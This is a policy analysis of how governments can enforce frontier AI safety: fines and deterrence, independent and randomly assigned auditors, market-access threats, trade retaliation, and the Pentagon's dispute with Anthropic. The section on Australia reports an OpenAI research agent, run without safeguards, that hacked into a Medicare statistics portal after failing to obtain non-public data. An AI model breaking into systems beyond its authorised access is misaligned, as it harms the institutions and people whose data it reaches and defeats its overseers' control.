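The order changed a developer's conduct faster than any safety law has. It took effect the same day, and Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards within 18 days. The Commission would struggle to match that speed even with interim measures, which require it to identify at least an apparent breach of the AI Act.

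The government acted quickly partly by skipping things that a safety law should include. It didn't publish the standard that Anthropic had failed to meet, so Google and OpenAI couldn't tell from the order what to fix. Anthropic had little time to contest the order before its customers lost access. The order's scope also fitted the danger poorly, since an American criminal can misuse a bypass as easily as a foreign one. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the case as an escalation in the use of export controls and advises developers to consider checking their users' nationality, though such checks would do little for safety.

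### When a fine deters

A fine deters a company that cares only about money when the fine multiplied by the probability of having to pay it is greater than the gain from breaking the rule.

Suppose a developer with a worldwide turnover of $20 billion could make an extra $100 million by skipping safety work and releasing a model early. The EU's maximum fine would be 3% of turnover, or $600 million. That fine would deter the developer if the chance of paying it were above about 17% ($100 million divided by $600 million). A $1 million penalty wouldn't deter the developer even if it were certain to pay.

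| Penalty | Amount | Probability needed to deter a $100 million gain |
|---|---|---|
| One violation of SB 53 | $1 million | No probability is high enough |
| One repeat violation of the RAISE Act | $3 million | No probability is high enough |
| EU fine at a third of the maximum | $200 million | Above 50% |
| FRONTIER Act, $1 million a day for a year | $365 million | Above 27% |
| EU fine at the maximum | $600 million | Above 17% |

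A developer is less likely to pay a fine than to get caught. Suppose the AI Office has a 50% chance of discovering the breach, the Commission then has a 50% chance of imposing the maximum fine, and the fine has an 80% chance of surviving in court. The developer then has a 20% chance of paying, which is just enough to deter it. If the chance of discovery falls to 40%, the chance of paying falls to 16% and breaking the rule becomes profitable. Hiring more evaluators may therefore deter developers as much as raising the maximum fine.

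The Commission also won't impose the maximum fine for every breach, because under Article 101 it must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. A fine of $60 million, a tenth of the maximum, would not deter a developer from a breach worth $100 million, even if the fine were certain.

Delay weakens a fine further. A company that can earn 8% a year on its money needs to set aside only about $408 million today to pay $600 million in five years. The probability of a fine needed to deter the company then rises from 17% to about 25%.

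American state penalties could grow if a court counted a single lapse as many violations. A developer that filed a required report 100 days late could owe California up to $100 million if each day were a separate violation, but at most $1 million if the whole delay counted as one. SB 53 doesn't settle how to count violations, so the attorney general's first case could matter more for how the court counts them than for the fine itself.

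Daily penalties also give a company a reason to end a violation, since it saves money whenever it stops. Once it has incurred a one-off fine, it may gain little by stopping. The FRONTIER Act would impose penalties by the day. The EU's procedural regulation mentions "periodic penalty payments" alongside fines, but it describes Article 101 only as a power to fine, so it is unclear whether the Commission can charge a model provider by the day.

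Even a small penalty can cost a developer a lot of revenue if the damage to its reputation drives customers away. If a court found that the developer in the example had lied about its safety tests and 1% of its business went elsewhere, the developer would lose $200 million in yearly revenue. A hospital or bank might well leave over such a finding. But customers can react only to what they know, and the Commission hasn't named the companies that received its requests. Keeping the names secret is fair to companies that may have done nothing wrong, but it also removes some of the pressure to answer well.

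Losing access to a market can cost more than any of these fines. If the same developer earned a quarter of its revenue in the EU, a ban on all its models there would cost it about $14 million in sales a day, and the lost revenue would exceed the maximum fine after about 44 days. The loss in profit would be smaller, and a ban on one model would cost less if customers switched to the developer's other models. Still, the threat of being ordered to withdraw a model is likely to worry a developer more than a fine it could fight in court for years.

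The deterrence formula also compares the fine with what the company gains, not with the harm it might cause. A developer with $20 billion in turnover couldn't pay for a disaster that cost $1 trillion, and no fine could undo deaths. The Commission's powers to examine a model and block its release therefore matter more against catastrophic risk than its power to fine. To use those powers in time, the Commission has to recognize the danger before release, which depends on the same 36 people.

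## Independent auditors

A regulator with few staff can require developers to hire outside experts to check their safety work. Without such checks, the regulator knows little beyond what companies report, and they have reasons to report favorably because bad news can delay a launch or lead to a lawsuit. An auditor helps if it can examine the company's internal work and gains nothing from a flattering report.

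Since 1933, American securities law has required companies that sell shares to the public to hire independent accountants to check their books. This safeguard failed at Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved accounts that hid huge debts. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. After Enron collapsed, Congress banned auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit and created a board to inspect the auditors.

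### An Illinois audit, step by step

From 2028, Illinois will require a yearly audit that could uncover a developer's failure to test a model as its safety framework promises. Suppose the framework says biologists will spend two weeks before each release trying to make the model help them create a pathogen, but they get only three days before a launch. The company could still truthfully say in its public report that experts tested the model. The details below follow the Illinois General Assembly's engrossed text of SB 315, which may differ in places from the signed act.

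The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee must not depend on the result. But the developer can hire someone else the following year, so an auditor that wants to keep the client has a reason to be lenient.

The auditor may see all materials "reasonably necessary" for its work, including unredacted versions of what the developer published, so it could ask for the test records and find the missing days. The developer can make the auditor read documents on the developer's premises and restrict copying and note-taking. The text doesn't expressly let the auditor run its own tests on the model.

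The auditor then decides whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, which includes following its own framework. The auditor doesn't have to judge whether the model is safe. The framework clearly promised two weeks of tests, so cutting them to three days broke that promise. If it had promised only "expert testing", the auditor might have found nothing wrong. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor also examines the company's internal controls, so it could ask whether any manager had the power to delay the launch.

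The auditor's report must describe material deviations, recommend improvements, and disclose the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Under the engrossed text, even the attorney general can request only a redacted report, although another provision implies that the state may hold unredacted ones. If the signed act has the same gap, a developer could withhold the most important pages from the state as trade secrets, and the attorney general might have to go to court to see them.

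An unfavorable audit report does not itself trigger a penalty. The attorney general would have to sue the developer for breaking its framework, and could seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. By then the model could have been on sale for months. A yearly audit can discourage a company from cutting corners on its next release, but it is likely to come too late to stop the current one.

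### California and the federal proposals

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Newsom signed two laws that regulate auditors, although the state has no audit requirement like the one in Illinois.

SB 813 (text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026) requires California's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs), which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Developers do not have to hire an IVO. An IVO may take payment from the company it assesses, at market rates and regardless of the result.

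AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors. From 2029, anyone selling audits of the controls that companies need to comply with state AI law must register. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not check their own work or assign someone who held a relevant job at the audited company in the past 12 months. They must also disclose any material gaps in the access they received, which would make it harder for a developer to withhold records and still get a clean report.

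The legislature weakened one of these safeguards. An earlier version of AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law forbids individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit.

The Great American AI Act, the June federal draft, had a more ambitious design. The table compares it with the state laws. The federal column draws on the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

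| Question | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | June federal draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a large frontier developer hire an auditor? | Yes, every year from 2028 | No | Yes |
| Who chooses the auditor? | The developer | The developer, if it wants an audit | The developer, from IVOs that CAISI has licensed |
| What does the auditor check? | Compliance and internal controls | An AI system's risks, or compliance with state law | Compliance, and whether the framework reduces catastrophic risk to an acceptable level |
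| Who gets the report? | The developer; the state and the public get redacted copies | The developer, under AB 1405 | CAISI, and state attorneys general who opt in |
| What can follow a bad finding? | The attorney general may sue over the breach | No automatic consequence | The IVO may refer violations to an attorney general |

The most valuable feature of the federal draft is that IVOs would have checked whether a framework is good enough. In the earlier example, a developer that had promised only three days of testing could pass the Illinois audit, but a federal IVO could conclude that three days was too short. The draft would also have let CAISI suspend or revoke the licenses of IVOs that broke its rules. Audits would reportedly have taken place every six months, though the official summary doesn't give an interval.

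The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026) would have let the section that gives CAISI its powers expire after three years. If the audit duty lasted longer, developers would have had to hire licensed auditors after CAISI had lost its authority to license them. Another clause in that section would have barred governments from regulating an AI company using information the company had given CAISI. A developer could have tried to use that clause to block enforcement based on an audit.

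A federal audit rule, such as the yearly one in the FRONTIER Act, could replace the Illinois rule even without preemption. Illinois's SB 315 lets the state accept compliance with a federal law instead of its own, but only if the federal law requires audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. An embedded evaluator could learn that the biologists were getting three days for the test in time to object. The evaluator could also hear why managers had shortened the test, which might be missing from a written record.

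American bank regulators have long stationed examiners inside the largest banks for similar reasons. Those examiners work for the government and have legal authority, while evaluators embedded in an AI company depend on its permission. Evaluators who share an office with the staff for months may also come to see problems as the staff do.

As of early December, no findings from an embedded evaluator at either company appear to be public. The pledges would mean more if the companies published their contracts with the evaluators. Outsiders could then see whether the evaluators can attend release decisions, whether they can publish criticism without the company's approval, and whether the company can dismiss them for it.

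### The Gujarat experiment

The strongest evidence on how to make auditors more honest comes from Gujarat, a state in western India that requires many polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit. The plants used to choose and pay their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year test of an alternative, conducted with the state's pollution regulator.

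The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One kept the old system. In the other, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid each auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Technicians then repeated the auditors' measurements at a random sample of the plants. In the second year, auditors earned more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (dust and soot in the air). The repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many of the false readings were just under the limit. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

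Plants under the new system also cut their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations, a modest change compared with the differences between plants. The heaviest polluters made the largest cuts, which makes sense because the regulator punished extreme violations most severely.

Some auditors worked under both systems, and they reported more truthfully for the plants that hadn't chosen them. This suggests the problem was mostly incentives rather than a few dishonest auditors. In 2015 Gujarat began assigning auditors at random across the program.

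The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the plants in the new system got them all at once. The fixed fee was also higher than most plants had been paying, so some auditors may have done better work because they could afford to. A legislature that copied only the random assignment might get weaker results.

### What carries over to AI

Frontier developers and their auditors have the same conflict of interest as the plants and auditors in Gujarat. Suppose an auditor earns $2 million a year in profit from a developer and hopes to keep the contract for five years. A harsh report could cost it $10 million. If a public office assigned the auditors and paid them from fees on developers, a developer could no longer punish an honest auditor by hiring another. If the office also repeated one audit in five and barred any auditor that had hidden a serious problem, an auditor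 that filed a false report would face a 20% chance of losing $10 million in future work, an expected loss of $2 million.

None of the American laws or bills described here assigns auditors in this way, even though doing so would be easy with so few companies. The June draft would have let CAISI collect fees from developers and IVOs to cover its own costs, so paying auditors from a similar fund would not have been a large change. California's SB 813 lets auditors take money from the companies they assess and relies on conflict-of-interest rules to keep them honest.

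Random assignment would do less to make auditors independent in AI than in Gujarat, because there may be only a few qualified auditors. If only three firms could audit OpenAI, each would expect to get the contract about every third year and might still want to stay on good terms with the company.

The bigger difference is that AI has no agreed equivalent of a pollution reading. In Gujarat, a technician could measure the same chimney again with the same kind of instrument and compare the result with a legal limit. If one testing team can't get a model to help design a pathogen, another may succeed by spending more time or using better prompts. The second result wouldn't prove that the first team had lied. There is also no law that sets the score at which a model becomes too dangerous to release.

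The re-checks would still work for many of the facts in a safety report. A second auditor could confirm how long the biologists worked, whether the tested version was the one the company released, and who could copy the model's weights. The developer would have to keep its logs and a copy of each tested version. The Gujarat method could therefore make developers describe their safety work more truthfully, but it would not settle whether that work was sufficient.

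### A market for private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose giving private firms a larger role. The government would decide what outcome it wants, such as a maximum level of risk, and license private regulators that can show their methods achieve it. Each developer would have to buy regulation from one of these firms, while the government would supervise the firms and revoke the licenses of those that failed.

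Hadfield and Clark argue that governments lack the money, skills and speed to write detailed rules for AI. A private regulator could pay engineers what developers pay them and change its tests when a new model came out. Competition would also reward a regulator that found a cheaper way to detect the same danger. If one regulator needed six weeks to test a model and another could test it equally well in two, developers would choose the second at no loss to the public.

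But developers would also choose a firm that took two weeks because it skipped the difficult tests. Something similar happened with car emissions checks in New York, where drivers choose among state-licensed private garages. Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, found that garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, also found that as the rating agency Fitch gained market share, its established rivals gave companies higher ratings that were worse at predicting default.

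Hadfield and Clark answer that the government must judge the private regulators by results and revoke licenses when necessary. That could work for common harms. If cars approved by one firm crashed twice as often as those approved by others, the government would soon notice. But a catastrophe that killed thousands of people might happen once in decades or never, and until then a lenient firm could have the same record as a strict one. The government would have to judge firms by less direct evidence, such as dangerous abilities the firms missed and someone else found.

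How the government pays these firms also matters. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a mathematical model of competing developers and private regulators, and warns against paying regulators only when they catch unsafe behavior. Developers would learn to behave well when regulators were watching closely, leaving regulators little to catch and little reason to improve their methods. The paper recommends paying regulators by default and withholding the money when they miss something they should have found. To do this, the government would need enough experts of its own to recognize what the regulators had missed, so private regulators would reduce but not eliminate its need for staff.

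California nearly tried this kind of market. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that the 2025 version would have let the attorney general designate private organizations to certify AI models and withdraw certification from those that fell short. A later version, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, would have had a new state commission write minimum and advanced standards for auditors to apply. The final law includes neither the certificates nor the commission.

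### Who is qualified to audit

Private auditing faces the same shortage of independent experts as the European Commission. California's 12-month rule is a reasonable compromise between keeping auditors independent and having enough of them, because it covers only people whose previous job involved the subject of the audit.

Accounting firms could fill part of the gap. SB 315 lets an auditor show competence by employing or contracting experts in frontier safety, so a large accounting firm could manage the audit and hire specialists for the technical parts. AB 1405 treats licensed accountants as meeting its independence standards if they follow their profession's rules. Accountants are used to checking records and reporting unwelcome findings to clients, but they may not know how to judge the quality of a test, even if they can confirm that it took place.

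The California Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier version of AB 1405 as premature. According to Citizen Portal, its representative told legislators that AI auditing had no objective standards for judging auditors' quality, and that a registry without them would create distrust. She had a point, since AB 1405 requires auditors to follow widely recognized standards only where suitable ones exist, and the state must publish a notice that registration is not an endorsement.

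But complete standards could take a long time, because nobody has much reason to write them until someone needs an audit. Congress required audited accounts in 1933, several years before American accountants had a committee that issued common accounting principles. Accountants could build on centuries of bookkeeping, though, so early AI audits will probably vary more in quality than early financial audits did.

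The state timetables are also poorly aligned. California does not have to publish its IVO criteria until 1 January 2028, the day the Illinois audit duty begins, and its registry may not open until a year later. Developers will probably have to choose their first Illinois auditors without a state list of qualified ones. MLex (2026) expects other states to follow California in 2027, which would increase demand for the same few experts.

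### Should an audit protect a company from lawsuits?

Suppose an AI agent breaks into a hospital's network and patients die. If their families sue the developer for negligence, they must normally show that it failed to take reasonable care. Under the 2025 version of SB 813, a court would have presumed that a developer with a certified model had taken reasonable care. To overcome that presumption, the families would have needed evidence of carelessness, most of which the developer would hold.

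Supporters of a liability shield can argue that it gives companies a reason to accept an audit they could otherwise refuse. But it would also give them another reason to pick a lenient auditor. If a certificate saved a developer $50 million in expected damages, the developer could afford to pay generously for an easy test.

California dropped the presumption. Under the final law, an audit that followed the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a lawsuit over harm. Negligence law treats industry custom similarly. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a tugboat company lost barges in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but a federal appeals court held the company liable because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Likewise, a developer could pass the usual audit and still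 have ignored an obvious danger.

The June federal draft would have protected the auditors instead, by making IVOs immune from claims over losses caused by models they had audited. Without immunity, small firms might refuse the work, since a single disaster could bankrupt them and few insurers would cover it. But immunity also gives auditors less reason to check carefully. In 2021 a French appeals court found the German certifier TÜV Rheinland negligent over breast implants that the manufacturer had filled with cheap industrial silicone. Under a rule like the draft's, the women who received the implants could not have sued the certifier.

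A better rule would limit an auditor's liability to a multiple of its fee unless it knowingly or recklessly approved a false report. A small firm could then afford insurance for ordinary mistakes but would still risk bankruptcy if it helped a developer hide a danger. A legislature that also wanted to give developers some legal protection should offer it only when a public office had chosen the auditor, so that developers could not gain that protection by picking a lenient one.

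## Market access, government contracts and retaliation as leverage

Governments can withhold things that developers want, such as access to customers and public contracts. A developer can threaten to withhold its products in return, or ask its home government to retaliate. Who gives way depends largely on which side would lose more if the other carried out its threat.

### When a threat to leave is credible

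A developer that cares only about money will stay in a market while the profit it expects there exceeds the cost of complying with local rules. Suppose a developer would earn $900 million a year in the EU before paying $150 million a year to comply with a new safety rule. Leaving would make it $750 million a year worse off, so the Commission can ignore a threat to leave. Now suppose a country of five million people, where the developer earns $20 million a year, requires a separate version of the model that costs $50 million a year. The developer would save $30 million a year by leaving, so the government should believe a threat to leave.

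A developer can also stay in a market but withhold one product. Suppose a new voice assistant would add $40 million a year to its European profit but carry a 10% yearly chance of a $600 million fine. The expected fine of $60 million a year exceeds the added profit, so the developer would withhold the assistant and keep selling its main model in the EU.

When a developer threatens to withdraw its model, the government has to estimate what the country would lose. If hospitals and businesses depend on the model and have no close substitute, losing it might cost them $2 billion a year. If a rival's model is nearly as good, the loss might be $200 million. A government whose rule prevents $500 million in expected harm a year should keep the rule in the second case but not in the first. Regulators therefore have more leverage before users come to depend on one supplier.

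A company may also accept a loss in one country to discourage other countries from adopting the same rule. In August 2023 Meta began blocking news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada rather than pay publishers under a new law. Google, whose search engine is much less useful without news, agreed to pay about C$100 million a year.

### What companies have kept out of Europe

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. Within days he said OpenAI had no plans to leave. Companies have more often delayed particular products.

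| Product | Company's stated reason | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot, left out of a wide release in May 2023 | It wanted to consult regulators first; Ireland's data protection authority said it lacked information about privacy | Google launched it in the EU in July 2023 with more privacy controls |
| Meta's AI assistant, postponed in June 2024 | Ireland's authority had asked Meta to delay training on Europeans' posts | Meta launched a text-only version in March 2025 and began the training in May |
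| Meta's Llama models that process images, withheld from July 2024 | Europe's regulatory environment was unpredictable | The licenses for Llama 3.2's image models and Llama 4 still excluded developers based in the EU |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones, postponed in June 2024 | The Digital Markets Act's rules on working with rival products could weaken privacy and security | Apple launched it at the end of March 2025 |

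Three of the four products reached Europeans within a year. In March 2025 the Commission told Apple in detail how to open the iPhone to rival devices, and Apple Intelligence still arrived in Europe later that month, which suggests that a regulator can wait out a delay without softening its rules. Ireland and Meta compromised. Meta could train on the posts but had to give people a better way to object.

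These cases are weak evidence of how developers would respond to a strict safety rule. All four disputes concerned personal data or competition, and three ended before the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025. The companies may also have had other reasons for delay, such as translation or a shortage of computing power, and blaming a regulator helps them argue for weaker rules. No frontier developer appears to have withdrawn its main model from the EU because of the AI Act.

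### When one jurisdiction's rule becomes the default

Companies that stay in a market sometimes apply its rules everywhere. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, called this the Brussels effect in a 2012 article and a 2020 book. She argues that it needs five conditions. The jurisdiction must have a large market, the capacity to enforce its rules and the political will to make them strict. The rules must cover something that can't easily move away, such as consumers. Companies must also find it cheaper to sell one version worldwide than to make several.

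Apple has applied some EU rules worldwide and others only in the EU. The EU required new phones to have USB-C charging ports from the end of 2024, and Apple changed the port on its new iPhones worldwide because a second hardware design would have been expensive. But when the Digital Markets Act made Apple allow rival app stores, Apple at first allowed them only in the EU, which it could do because software can check where a customer lives.

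Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung applied the idea to AI in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). They expected companies to follow parts of the AI Act outside Europe, and other governments to copy parts of it. They also argued that a company is more likely to keep a single version if a rule affects an early stage of development, because separate versions would then duplicate more of the work.

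Rules on training may spread further beyond the country or bloc that sets them than rules on use. Suppose training a model costs $1 billion, and the EU requires developers to remove certain data on dangerous viruses beforehand. Training a second model for Europe could cost another $1 billion, so most developers would remove the data for everyone. If the EU instead required chatbots to refuse certain questions, a developer could add a filter for European users for a tiny fraction of that and leave the American version unchanged.

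The AI Act's duties on frontier models mostly fall between these extremes. A developer that tests a model for the AI Office learns something about the model it sells everywhere, and better protection against theft covers the same model weights worldwide. But the Act doesn't require a developer to extend the safeguards it adds for EU users to users elsewhere. This is a serious gap for catastrophic risk, because the harm could still cross borders.

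A rule may not spread to other markets even when building a separate version for one market is expensive. Meta withheld its image models from European developers instead of changing them for everyone or building European versions.

### Retaliation by a home government

A developer unwilling to give up a foreign market can hope that its own government will oppose the rules there. On 21 July 2026, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* that members of Congress had requested an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the United States investigate foreign practices it considers unfair and respond with tariffs.

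The Commission fined Google €890 million two days later. About half the sum was for favoring Google's own services in search results, and the rest was for stopping app developers from steering customers to cheaper offers outside its Play store. According to The Straits Times' *Trump says EU to pay ‘very big price’ for Google fine*, President Trump said on 24 July that he would "immediately initiate" a Section 301 investigation and expected a substantial tariff. Mason's *Trump threatens fresh EU tariffs after $1 billion Google antitrust fine* reports that Google thanked the administration for its engagement.

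Four months later the investigation had not begun. SBS's *트럼프 행정부, 한국·EU·호주 디지털 규제 무역법 301조 조사 검토* cites a Politico report of 22 November that the US Trade Representative (USTR) was preparing to investigate digital rules in the EU, South Korea and Australia. On 25 November USTR (2026) announced Section 301 findings against the EU and 13 other economies, but they concerned excess manufacturing capacity.

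The US has proposed a tariff of up to 15% on EU goods, which could rise to 20% if Washington finds consultations or the EU's existing commitments unsatisfactory, according to National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026). The 2025 US-EU trade agreement includes a vague promise to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", so the administration could try to use the higher rate against digital rules.

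The EU sells roughly €500 billion of goods to the United States each year. An extra five percentage points of tariff would amount to €25 billion a year, about 28 times the Google fine, before accounting for exemptions or a fall in sales. American importers would pay the duty and pass some of it on to customers, so the threat would be costly for the United States to carry out. But much of the harm in Europe would fall on carmakers and other exporters that have nothing to do with AI, which would give them good reason to lobby the Commission to back down.

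Such threats have worked before. In June 2025 Canada dropped its tax on digital services two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. That September, Reuters reported that the Commission had delayed a fine on Google's advertising business while it waited for the United States to cut tariffs on European cars. The Commission still imposed the €2.95 billion fine a few days later.

There is no comparable public evidence that trade pressure has changed how the Commission enforces the AI Act. Its powers over general-purpose models took effect on schedule on 2 August, nine days after Trump's threat. The Commission sent its first requests for information that month and questioned OpenAI and Anthropic again in November. Uuk also cites a Financial Times report that Brussels has renewed its push for a global AI agreement since the midterms weakened Trump.

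A request for information is a weak test of the Commission's resolve, though, because it does little harm to an American company. A large fine or an order to withdraw a model would be a much better test. In Soares, Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a French nonprofit, predicted that the first three to six months of enforcement would set the tone for years. The sixth month ends in early February 2027.

The case that American pressure led the EU to weaken the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus is somewhat stronger. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that EU officials had discussed changes to the Act with the Trump administration, and the final package postponed the duties on high-risk systems to December 2027. But more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, had also asked for a pause, and the technical standards companies needed were late. The Omnibus did not delay the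 Commission's power to enforce the rules on frontier models, and it gave the AI Office more authority over developers' own products. If American pressure had been the main cause, American frontier developers would probably have gained more from the package.

A developer's home government can also block foreign access to a product that another country's regulator is trying to control. The US order of June 2026 barred all foreign nationals, including customers in Europe, from two Anthropic models. The EU's threat to close its market gives it less leverage if the US can cut off supply first.

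### Australia after the Medicare breach

Australia had no frontier safety law when an OpenAI agent broke into a government website, so the government had to respond to a foreign company that had not clearly violated any duty to report.

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, OpenAI was running an internal agent without the usual safeguards to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and texts tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. The agent failed to get non-public data from a health research agency, then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records.

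OpenAI had documented the breach internally by 12 August, during a review of past training and test runs. It told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September. HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack* reports that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles had met Altman about a week before OpenAI told the agency.

The company emailed its warning to an address for cybersecurity tips from the public. Services Australia's staff first saw it almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email. A law requiring developers to report incidents would not have sped up the government's handling of the warning.

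OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. Altman had declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Kwon said staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical contacts. He said the company would now notify those affected by an incident before fully understanding it. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that OpenAI had told New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours.

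No Australian law required OpenAI to change its conduct in this way. But OpenAI was also facing questions in Europe and the United States over the Hugging Face intrusion, so the change can't be attributed to Australian pressure alone. The Australian government also depended on the company's honesty. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) notes that the breach might have gone undiscovered without OpenAI's email.

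On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a government review. The recommendation on mandatory reporting, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is only to "consider" it, although The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) describes it as settled. The government plans to legislate in 2027 and create a regulator with what Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) calls "significant penalties".

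Australia is considering duties that include safety controls throughout development, published safety frameworks and independent evaluations, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*. These look much like the duties in California and the EU, which fits Siegmann and Anderljung's expectation that governments would copy one another.

Officials will also consider making it a crime for a company to fail to prevent serious harm by its AI. Hacking offenses usually require someone to intend the unauthorized access, and OpenAI says nobody there did. Australia already has a similar offense for foreign bribery, under which a company can be guilty of an employee's bribe unless it had adequate procedures to prevent it. HeadTopics does not expect OpenAI to face consequences for the June breach, and adds that companies that report on time may get some protection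 from penalties. That protection makes sense when only the developer knows about a breach.

Australia's market is small, but the country has land and power for data centers. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reported in September that the breach had increased scrutiny of data center approvals. A government that attached safety conditions to those approvals would have leverage over a developer before anything went wrong. Albanese's desire for the investment and developers' ability to build in other countries limit this leverage.

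### A representative the regulator can reach

Some governments require a foreign company to appoint a local representative who answers to the regulator. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires this of AI companies that have no office there and exceed a threshold, such as one million daily Korean users or one trillion won in yearly revenue. The representative submits safety documents to the government, and the law treats the representative's violations as the company's own. The maximum fine for not appointing one is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

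Under Article 54 of the EU AI Act, a provider from outside the EU must appoint a representative before it puts a general-purpose model on the market. The representative keeps the technical documentation for ten years and answers the AI Office's requests. If the provider fails to meet its obligations, the representative must resign and tell the AI Office why. Providers of open-source models are exempt unless the models pose systemic risk.

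A representative gives a regulator a person to question and an address for legal papers. The developer's money and models usually stay abroad, so the regulator still needs the threat of cutting off market access to enforce any order.

Requiring OpenAI to appoint a local representative would probably not have made it warn Australia sooner. The company already had staff there, and it still took 29 days to send an email. Australia lacked a deadline for reporting and an office ready to receive the report. A representative could make both work better, especially if the law required the company to tell the representative about incidents immediately.

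### The Pentagon as a customer

A government that buys AI can set conditions without passing a law. The Pentagon tried this with Anthropic to get fewer restrictions on the company's model, Claude. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. That September, the department insisted on using Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic says it dropped every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

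On 27 February 2026 Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the company a supply chain risk. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026) notes that the government had historically reserved this label for foreign adversaries. Hegseth sent formal notices on 4 March under two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

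| | Designation under 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Designation under 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal trial court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| Rulings | Judge Rita Lin blocked it on 26 March and ruled it unlawful on 27 August | A panel upheld it by 2 to 1 on 25 September |
| Present effect | None | The Pentagon can remove Claude, and contractors can't use it in their work for the department |

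Judge Lin found that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public and had given the company no chance to respond. She also doubted that officials feared sabotage. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that days before the designation, Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply its technology.

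The D.C. Circuit's majority said it had "no quarrel" with her conclusions but was applying a different statute, which it read as not requiring a bad motive on Anthropic's part. The judges held that the Pentagon could reasonably fear Anthropic would stop Claude from doing authorized military work, because the company builds restrictions into the model. Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government.

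Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would grant the request, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings for the executive. The court appears not to have ruled on the request by early December.

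The Pentagon had less leverage than its size suggests because it depended on the product. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* cites a report that the military was still using Claude in its bombing campaign in Iran in March, weeks after the president ordered agencies to stop using it. Anthropic has kept its two restrictions.

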